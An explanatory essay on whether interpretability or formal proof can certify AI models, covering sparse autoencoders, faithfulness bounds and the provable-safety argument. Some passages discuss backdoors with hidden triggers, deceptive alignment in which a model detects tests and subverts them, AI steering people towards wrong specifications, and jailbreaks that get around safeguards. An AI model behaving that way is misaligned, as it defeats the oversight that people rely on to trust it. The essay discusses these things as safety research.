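# Interpretability, Formal Verification and the Certification of AI Models

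## What would it take to certify an AI model?

Most current AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Developers design a training process that adjusts these numbers automatically until the network does well on its training examples. They can do this without understanding the mechanisms that result, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand them.

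Two fields of research bear on that gap. Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers a trained network into parts and algorithms that people can understand. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement. Some researchers want to base AI safety on proof, and some of them doubt that interpretability alone could ever be enough. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. One proposed route to such proof is program extraction, in which the algorithm a network has learned is turned into readable code by examining the network. Another is vericoding, in which an AI writes both a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets a given requirement.

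Certification here means a checkable guarantee that a model meets a formal requirement over a stated set of inputs. The word also has a regulatory sense, as when Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, mention the strict safety certification that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass. As used here, it doesn't imply a law, a standard or an approving body.

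### Inside a trained network

A neural network passes numbers through units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors (its weights), adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and usually puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. A very popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes as a kind of switch. It lets a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Without a non-linear function, each output of the network would be just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many layers the network had.

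A unit's activation is the number it produces for a particular input. Weights stay the same once training ends, while activations change with every input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

One ReLU is enough to compute the larger of two numbers:

f(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

The identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b holds for every pair of real numbers. If a is at least as large as b, the ReLU returns a − b, and adding b gives a. If a is smaller, the ReLU returns zero, and adding b gives b. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, starts from this identity and works up to the maximum of six numbers. In a strictly layered network, b cannot skip the hidden layer as it does in the formula, but two extra hidden units can carry it through, because b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

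Anyone can read off what f does from its weights. Language models have billions of weights and other kinds of layer, notably attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. Reading off what a model does from its weights is hopeless at that scale, so interpretability researchers have to find larger units of meaning.

### What interpretability researchers look for

Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The obvious parts to start with are the network's single units, or neurons, but one neuron is often active for several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

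Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that they take to represent one concept each. They then look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that they think carry out one behaviour each.

To find features, researchers often train a replacement network, which imitates part of the model but has only a few features active at any time. A sparse autoencoder is a replacement network that reconstructs the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder is a replacement network that takes a layer's input and is trained to reproduce the layer's output.

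The imitation is imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for an 18-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic. On a varied set of prompts with the easy cases removed, their largest version gave the same most likely next word-piece as the original half the time. Even a replacement that matched every output might use a different mechanism to produce it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or a replacement matches what the original network computes. Researchers test it by pushing a feature up or down inside the original and checking whether the rest of the network changes as the explanation predicts.

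In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a valid mechanistic explanation to trace a step-by-step causal chain and to yield predictions that could fail. Testing these predictions can refute the explanation or make it more credible, but no number of successful predictions can prove it true.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification begins with a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do. For neural networks it usually has the form given in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025):

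for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Here P is a condition on the input and Q a condition on the output. The inputs that satisfy P make up the stated domain, and the proof covers only those inputs. An input in the domain whose output violates Q is a counterexample, and a single counterexample disproves the claim. Failing to find one does not prove the claim, as *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) points out for adversarial attacks, which are automated searches for inputs that make a network fail. A verifier has to establish that no counterexample exists.

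For many tasks, nobody can write down a Q that fully defines the right answer. Albarghouthi gives the example of recognising cats. People use deep learning for such tasks precisely because they cannot define them mathematically. Verification researchers therefore settle for partial properties, such as that making a photograph slightly brighter must not change its label. In some cases they can specify the right answer in full. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) deals with a network that estimates a camera's position and viewing angle from an image. A formal description of the scene determines the right answer, so researchers can bound the network's error on every input of interest.

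Requirements about consequences, such as never causing injury, also need what Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model. This is a formal description of the environment from which one can derive an output's effects. Whether anyone can write adequate specifications and world models for open-ended settings is a separate dispute.

The proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small trusted program, called a proof checker, confirms that every step is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a program at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need to trust that code, but they do not have to follow the proof, and it does not matter whether a mathematician or an untrusted AI produced it. The checker cannot determine whether the property being proved is the right one to require.

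### One weight slightly wrong

Training rarely ends on exact round numbers. Suppose it produced this network instead of f:

g(a, b) = ReLU(1.01a − b) + b

And suppose the specification is that, for all a and b between 0 and 10, the output lies within 0.1 of max(a, b).

A tester might try every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 10, 121 pairs, and round each output to the nearest whole number. Every pair passes, but the rounding hides a real error, and the test does not cover fractions such as 3.7 or anything above 10. A more careful tester who looks at unrounded outputs gets 5.05 for the pair (5, 2) and exactly 5 for the pair (2, 5). This reveals the error, but the tester can report only the largest error found so far. The largest possible error occurs only at a = 10, a value that random draws from the range would almost never produce.

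The best-known statement of this limitation comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. He knew of an exception, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. If the set of inputs is finite, testing all of them is a proof. The 121 tests therefore prove that the rounded output is right for those 121 pairs.

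An interpretability researcher would look inside the network and explain that the hidden unit computes how far a exceeds b, and the output adds b back. Forcing the hidden unit to zero supports this explanation, because the output becomes b. Unlike the tests, the explanation also gives a reason to expect sensible behaviour on untried pairs. But a researcher who reads 1.01 as "roughly 1" will miss the error and the fact that it grows with a. For the pair (1000, 0), the output should be 1000 under this explanation, but g gives 1010.

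The proof uses the exact weight and checks each case. Because a is not negative, 1.01a is at least a, so the three rows below cover every pair in the domain.

| Where b lies | g(a, b) | max(a, b) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| b ≤ a | 1.01a | a | 0.01a |
| a < b ≤ 1.01a | 1.01a | b | 1.01a − b, which is less than 0.01a |
| b > 1.01a | b | b | 0 |

In the top two rows the ReLU outputs 1.01a − b, and adding b leaves 1.01a. In the middle row b is larger than a, so 1.01a − b is less than 0.01a. The error therefore never exceeds 0.01a, and since a is at most 10, it never exceeds 0.1.

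The error reaches the bound of 0.1 at (10, 0), where the output is 10.1. Outside the domain, the bound can fail: at (20, 0) the output is 20.2, an error of 0.2. Some pairs outside the domain still satisfy the bound, such as (20, 30), which gives exactly 30, but the proof doesn't cover them. The proof also treats a and b as exact real numbers, whereas computers round, so a certificate for the running program would have to account for rounding. The people who wrote the specification have to decide whether an error of 0.1 is tolerable.

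### Testing, explaining and proving on trained networks

Developers of large models rely mostly on tests, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can support a statistical claim. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (At the commonly used 95% confidence level, the same record supports only a limit of about three per million.) The inference holds as long as conditions stay the same, but they may change if, for example, other drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The inference is even weaker when people deliberately look for failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating a model behind ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of the model's release.

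Researchers have so far combined explanation and proof mainly in very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a larger version of the max example. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks use a simple mechanism in which the attention layer gives exponentially more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever has the most weight to the output.

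There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. This brute-force proof showed that the model's average accuracy was 99.92%, but the computation it needs grows very rapidly as the list of numbers gets longer. Gross and colleagues used part of their explanation to cut the computation by a factor of roughly four million while still guaranteeing an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that relied more heavily on the explanation needed only about one-sixteenth of that reduced computation, but its guarantee fell to 70.2%.

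The loss comes from whatever the explanation leaves out. The function g had one stray hundredth, which the proof could track exactly. A trained network has many small deviations that look like noise, and a proof that does not track each of them has to allow for their worst possible combination, even if in practice they mostly cancel.

This makes proof a demanding test of an explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used it to test two earlier teams' conflicting explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement with the same effect. One team had backed its explanation with interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where that explanation could not be true, the results still seemed to support it. Neither explanation yielded a useful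 guarantee of the networks' accuracy.

Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had overlooked. Their fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, although brute force showed that these were accurate too. Many of them turned out not to work as the explanation described, which the researchers discovered only because the proofs had failed. They do not take a failed proof to refute an explanation, since the explanation can be partly right and the step from explanation to bound can be too pessimistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the method as a gold standard for judging explanations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds from it for much larger models.

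## Why do provable-safety advocates say interpretability is not enough?

The best-known case for this view comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. In their 2023 paper, they claim that interpretability had made more fundamental progress in the previous year than all of traditional neuroscience, and they want much more of it. But they dispute how much safety anyone can infer from its results.

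They name three goals for the field: to diagnose whether an AI system is trustworthy, to make it more trustworthy, and to guarantee that it is. They write that the guarantee will come if interpretability tools can convert what a network has learned into verified code. That statement alone doesn't exclude other ways to get a guarantee, but they also hold that only mathematical proof is absolutely trustworthy and that the insides of language models look far too messy for easy verification. Together, these claims leave verified code as nearly the only way to get the guarantee.

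### Getting the algorithm out of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally be verified programs rather than neural networks. Neural networks would discover the algorithms that those programs implement.

They see two ways to turn a trained network into a program. The first is for the network to write down what it knows, much as a physicist can state how objects fall. They suspect that this takes at least human-level intelligence, so it would work only once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which may be too late. The second is to give another AI full access to the network and have it work out the algorithm by examining the network's internals. They call this artificial neuroscience, and they see it as the role of mechanistic interpretability.

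One research challenge in their paper shows what they would count as success. Someone trains a network on data produced by a known algorithm, such as lists of numbers before and after sorting. Given the network, and perhaps its training data, researchers must find a way to recover the algorithm or an equivalent one automatically. A labelled map of the network's features would not be enough, because nobody could run it or prove that it sorts.

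If people used an explanation as evidence that a network was safe, a mistake in it could hide a danger. A mistake during extraction does less harm. If the second AI misreads the network and writes a program that behaves differently, the program may be less useful than the network, but it is what runs and what the proof covers. Its safety then depends on the specification, not on how faithfully the AI explained the network.

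Tegmark's emphasis has shifted since the paper. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described an "AI neuroscientist" that studies a trained network and rebuilds its algorithm in a form easier to verify. In a later talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) put more weight on AI systems that export their own knowledge. He conjectured that the share of its knowledge that a network can export grows with its intelligence, noting that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. The abstract of a more recent talk, *Neural network interpretability* (Tegmark, 2026), describes this self-export into formally verified code as the ultimate interpretability challenge.

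The conjecture rests on an analogy with human experience, but there is also evidence against it in that experience. People recognise cats effortlessly, yet programmers never managed to describe the process well enough for a computer to match them. The conjecture also does not resolve the concern about timing raised in the 2023 paper. If it is true, self-export works best on the most capable systems, which people most need to be able to control before building them.

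### The steps of the argument

Tegmark and Omohundro do not set out their reasoning as a list, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI systems will be adversaries, or tools of human adversaries, so a safety measure that usually works is not good enough.
2. Any evidence short of proof can be mistaken, and an adversary can manipulate it.
3. If a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
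4. A sufficiently capable adversary may well find that way.
5. Systems on which human survival depends therefore need proofs.
6. Because language models are too messy to verify easily, developers should move what the models have learned into code.

Provable-safety advocates directly criticize safety tests and training on human feedback. They do not argue separately that interpretability findings are weak evidence. Those findings fall under the second step because that step covers everything except proof.

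The argument depends largely on whether there is an adversary. In the 2023 talk, Tegmark said that guardrails "try" to prevent harm, and that against a superintelligent opponent "trying is not enough". He wanted it to be impossible for such an opponent to launch a nuclear war or release a designer pandemic. A failure on one input in a billion billion would hardly matter without an opponent, because nobody would be likely to encounter it, but its rarity offers little protection when an opponent is searching for it.

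This also explains an oddity in Tegmark and Omohundro's comparison with medicine. They want AI developers to prove safety before deployment, as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. But drug companies do that with clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence, not mathematical proof. Trials are adequate partly because a drug does not seek out the patients it will harm. When Tegmark turned to policy in the 2023 talk, he asked for something weaker than proof. He said AGI should be illegal without "quantitative safety bounds at least", and a bound on the probability of harm would satisfy that.

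### Why greater capability is said to make matters worse

An explanation that accounts for most of a network's behaviour still leaves some of it unexplained, and the replacement networks described earlier leave a large part unexplained. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical paper on a similar problem in training, in which Wolf and colleagues (2023) concluded that if training weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it, an attacker can still bring it out with the right prompt. Tegmark and Omohundro do not apply this to explanations, but it extends to them naturally, because the unexplained part is where a capable attacker would have the best chance of finding something the defenders had missed.

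Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that tests are not enough, because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. In the extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, and make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Developers can reply that they will have capable AI too and can search for flaws before release. That helps, but a single serious flaw that they miss can be enough for an attacker.

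Capable systems might also manipulate the evidence about themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro write that in an adversarial setting it is very easy to manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one form of this, deceptive alignment, in which a model detects signs that it is being tested and acts to subvert the test. They raise it as a problem for testing, and interpretability researchers could answer that looking inside a model is a way to catch it. The objection would apply to interpretability only if the model could also affect what researchers find inside it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite work on AI systems deceiving people, but they give no example of a model misleading someone who was reading its activations.

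The same worry applies to the advocates' own plan for writing specifications. They want people to write them with help from AGI, so that no desirable property is left out. If an untrustworthy AI steered those people towards the wrong specification, the proof checker would not detect the error.

Another worry is that a model more capable than its examiners may use concepts that people have no name for. Researchers usually describe features in words, and these concepts might have no adequate description. Tegmark and Omohundro do not raise this worry. Dalrymple comes close to it in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, when he says that the best solutions to large problems will be incomprehensibly complex, as a modern computer chip already is. However, he was talking about designs that an AI would produce, not concepts inside the AI.

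All three respond to the problem of complexity by saying that people don't need to follow the proof. Dalrymple does want people to understand the scientific assumptions behind the proof, and he expects these assumptions to be barely comprehensible to the scientific community as a whole. A specification of what a system may do also doesn't have to name the concepts the system uses to decide what to do. This is an advantage over explanation, provided that people can state the requirement in their own terms.

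### Does a missing proof mean that a system can fail?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which applies to first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A statement with no proof is therefore false in at least one such structure.

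That structure need not be the one people care about. Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements about the ordinary whole numbers have no proof from the usual axioms. These statements fail only in unusual structures that satisfy the same axioms.

Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this difficulty by pointing out that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. Checking every case would in principle settle the matter, as with the 121 tests of the function g. So for a finite machine either a proof or a violation exists, and showing this doesn't require Gödel's theorem.

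The step is therefore correct as a claim about which proofs exist. It is much weaker as a claim about which proofs anyone can find. Consider a language model that reads prompts of exactly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible prompts is

50,000^100 ≈ (10^4.7)^100 = 10^470

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each had checked a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered about 10^107 prompts, a negligible fraction of the total. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues checked by brute force had only about 10^7 possible inputs.

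A proof does not have to check inputs one by one. The three-row table for the function g covered infinitely many pairs of numbers. Some important property of a language model may also have a short proof, but this is not guaranteed. A failed search for a proof does not show whether the system is unsafe, the researchers missed a short proof, or every proof is too long to write down. Wu and colleagues faced this uncertainty on a small scale with the accurate networks for which their method gave no guarantee.

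Tegmark and Omohundro argue that AI will do the hard work of finding proofs, since checking a proof is far easier than discovering it. They add that splitting a proof into parts makes the search much shorter. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each extra symbol, there are 2^100 candidates of length 100, or about 10^30. Finding two separate proofs of length 50 requires a search through only 2 × 2^50 candidates, or about 2 × 10^15. Splitting cannot help if every proof is astronomically long. It also requires a system whose parts can be verified separately, which is one reason they want code.

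The next step in the argument also has a gap, because a violation can exist without an adversary being able to find it. For example, a computer might unlock with a secret key of 128 binary digits. The property "nobody without the key can get in" is strictly false, because a stranger might guess the key, but there are about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, so the risk is negligible. Some flaws in an AI system could be equally hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite theoretical cryptography as a model of rigorous security, but most proofs in that field rely on the unproven assumption that certain computations are hard. When they set out this step, they claim only that a powerful AGI "may well" find the flaw, which is reasonable. Elsewhere in the paper they call this very likely, which the theorem does not support.

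Nobody can rule out a violation without a proof, however much of the network researchers have explained. An explanation may make a violation seem unlikely or help someone find a proof, but it does not replace one. This weaker conclusion still matters for certification.

Even a proof applies only to the system it describes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof to the hardware, including sensors that detect tampering. They list most of the work this would require as unsolved research problems.

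Some sceptics doubt that proof is available. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that even if someone managed to build a safe AI system, proving it safe would be impossible. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would never stray far from its initial goal. Goertzel makes an exception for fictitious designs that need an infeasible amount of computation. He also warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. These are informed judgements rather than impossibility results, and the finite-machine argument above shows that such a proof is not logically impossible. It is harder to dismiss the doubt that people and their AI tools could produce one in practice.

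### Guarantees for a model that nobody understands

The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues has 17 authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, so its differences from the 2023 paper are not a dispute between two separate groups. The later paper describes more uses for interpretability as evidence, but its main proposal depends less on interpretability.

One of these uses is to strengthen the statistical case for a system's safety. Engineers often estimate a system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts. If a car has two obstacle detectors, each of which misses at most one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, then both miss the same obstacle at most once in a million cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that interpretability might permit similar reasoning about a single large model by breaking its internal representations into parts. But the calculation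 is invalid if the failures are not independent, as when an attacker finds an input that defeats both parts at once. Like a self-driving car's test record, such evidence also holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that interpretability is useful but cannot give assurances as strong as those of formal verification.

Provable-safety advocates mainly propose checking the system, or each of its outputs, against a specification and a world model. If the check succeeds, the guarantee holds even if the AI remains uninterpretable. People ideally need to understand the world model instead. Tegmark and Omohundro had already written that even inscrutable AI systems could be required to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. But in their final vision, the only AGI that anyone deploys is code that carries its own proof.

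Dalrymple and colleagues treat replacing networks with code as a complementary approach. They also discuss an alternative to their own framework that uses no separate world model, which is to extract an AI's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) and prove safety guarantees about it directly. This might be easier where nobody can build a good enough world model, but it might be harder where the policy is far more complex than the world it operates in. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They regard the choice between the two as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain. The 2023 paper called provable safety the only path to controllable AGI and relied on extraction as one means to it, whereas the 2024 paper recommends a portfolio that includes testing, interpretability and several kinds of formal guarantee.

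Dalrymple later led a research programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that the programme did not aim to prove an AI safe. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they keep it in an engineered container. The AI would work in a sealed environment and produce software together with a proof that the software meets certain criteria, and people would take out only the software. The sealed environment also covers a stage that Tegmark and Omohundro say little about, when a network has to run while developers train it and others study it, before any verified code exists. The finished software could include small neural networks, as long as each does a single job that people can check.

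ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that rapid progress in frontier AI has since led the programme to stop investing in specialised AI systems that would use its tools and to broaden the tools themselves. Dalrymple, who has left the programme, still thinks the original plan is technically feasible. But he said in the interview that the tools would have had to be ready by now to keep dangerous AI from being deployed, and that he no longer expects the major powers to agree to slow down. He now expects many AI systems to turn out well aligned, and hopes they will use formal proofs to establish trust among themselves and defend against those that are not well aligned.

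## How complete and reliable are current explanations of large models?

Proponents of provable safety treat interpretability findings as evidence that falls short of proof. Researchers have measured three ways in which these findings fall short. An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out part of what the model does, unfaithful if what it describes differs from what the model computes, and non-unique if an incompatible explanation fits the same behaviour equally well.

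Some of these problems matter more than others for certification. A proof can use an incomplete explanation if it also limits the effect of whatever is missing. It also requires only one valid explanation, however many others exist. But if nobody knows how much an explanation may differ from the model, a property that holds for the explanation may fail in the model.

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

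The two main kinds of replacement network both have a single hidden layer, usually a very wide one, in which each unit is a feature. For example, GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019, represents each token with 768 numbers between its layers, and one sparse autoencoder for it has 24,576 features.

Write h for the list of activations that the replacement reads and y for the list that it should output. It first computes how active each feature is (z), and from that its output (ŷ):

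z = ReLU(E h + p)

ŷ = D z + q

Here E and D are grids of weights, and p and q are lists of biases. Each column of D is the pattern of activity that belongs to one feature, and ŷ adds up these patterns in proportion to how active the features are. In a sparse autoencoder y is simply h, so the network learns to copy its input. The standard training objective, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, is to make this quantity small on average:

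‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero so that people have only a short list to read. The number λ sets the trade-off between them.

A small example shows why an error remains. Suppose h is (3, 0.2), the autoencoder has one feature for each of the two numbers, and λ is 0.5. For each number t, the feature's activation z should minimise (t − z)² + 0.5z, so the best z is t − 0.25, or zero if t is below 0.25. The output is therefore (2.75, 0), with the strong signal slightly weakened and the faint one lost. Some designs avoid the weakening by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k most active features, but they still drop everything else.

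A transcoder uses the same equations but imitates a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately, so its target y is MLP(h). This is harder than copying h, because the transcoder has to reproduce a computation. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

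Researchers then label each feature, usually by having a language model summarise the texts that activate it. The original model, however, uses y, which is ŷ plus an error. The error affects the model's computation but has no features to label, so that part of the model stays unexplained.

### What the explanations leave out

Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest replacement, with 30 million features, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in October 2024. The replacement's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy. The lowest error for their smaller, 18-layer model was about 11.5%. For each model, larger replacements had smaller errors.

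To explain a single response, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. They fill the gap between the replacement model and the original with error nodes, which influence the rest of the graph but which nobody can interpret. Sometimes these nodes obscure everything of interest. When the model refused a harmful request written in garbled spelling, for example, the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the garbled words was an error node. They note that a poor reconstruction is unsurprising for a prompt so unlike typical text, but attackers are likely to try unusual text.

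The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they do not show why the model moved information from one place to another. In one test, the model had to choose which of three years the Second World War ended in. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt, but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one successful case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They write that even in successful cases, the graphs captured only a small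 fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is a share of prompts, so it does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model.

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can't check the features a sparse autoencoder finds against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far rarer than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a good result. Yet three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. If the same is true of real models, an autoencoder can reproduce activations well and still have no feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

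The usual tests might not reveal the omission. Using activations from real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions that had some components held at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

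A more practical test is whether the features carry the information that a safety monitor needs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the model Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) of kinds absent from the detectors' training data. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the activations, and it was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even its training examples. A classifier using about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on new ones. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, citing these results and disappointing ones from other groups.

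The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments do not test whether a set of features is complete, because even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that generalise better than an ordinary probe. This is a fair objection to the comparison between classifiers, but it does not apply to another of the team's results. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction did significantly worse on new kinds of prompt than one trained on the original activations. A perfect reconstruction would have given both probes identical data, so the autoencoder must have lost or distorted some information relevant to harmful intent.

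The DeepMind team did find the features helpful for spotting misleading patterns in their own datasets. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels, Tegmark and colleagues got similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods.

### How far a replacement can depart from the model

An explanation can also be wrong about the parts it covers. Researchers usually look for such mistakes by intervening in the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in their graphs correlated reasonably well (0.72) with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. One layer after an intervention, the original model and the replacement model responded similarly, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

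Interventions can mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small language model that had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also carried over to reworded and new questions. This showed that the model depended on the 12 neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information specific to each question. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with their values from other questions barely changed the model's preference.

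All these checks use samples of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead proved limits on the mismatch for every point in a stated domain. They studied small open models: GPT-2, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B.

The researchers first tested whether a model's dominant features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. The changes ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to having a language model reword everything except one target word. They recorded the activations at the target word for each wording, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point that most changed the list of the 20 most active features. Some points in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so the results describe bad cases that a search can find, not the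 average effect of a paraphrase.

Their measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If two lists of 20 have n features in common, the index is n / (40 − n). The table gives the overlap in the worst layer of each model.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
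| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The GPT-2 autoencoder did worst. About 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained after one synonym (an index of 0.27), and about 2 remained after a full rewording (0.05). In all the other rows, more than half of the features remained after one synonym, but only about 4 to 11 remained after a full rewording.

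A low overlap does not prove that a replacement is unfaithful. If new wording changes what the model computes, the features of a faithful replacement should change as well. Conversely, a replacement that always showed the same 20 features would score a perfect 1 and be useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also compared each replacement's output with its target. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the model if, for every h in the box,

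|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| ≤ δ for every entry i

The faithfulness gap is the smallest δ that no mismatch in the box exceeds. The researchers could not compute it exactly, so they found lower and upper bounds. If an adversarial search finds a point with a mismatch of 2, the gap is at least 2. For the upper bound, a verifier calculates a region that must contain every possible mismatch in the box. If no entry in that region exceeds 5, the gap is at most 5.

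For the Llama autoencoder at layer 1, the median lower and upper limits were 0.055 and 0.225 after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.187 and 1.935 after a full rewording. The gap generally widened in later layers. For GPT-2, both the lower and upper limits rose, so cautious proofs alone do not explain the widening.

Training can narrow the gap. Ladner and Althoff retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 with an objective that also penalised the size of the region calculated by the verifier. This cut the certified upper bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which makes the output easier to read. But the bound was still about 50 for the median sentence, whereas the box of activations extended only about 0.7 to either side of its centre. And only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20, though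 more may in fact stay.

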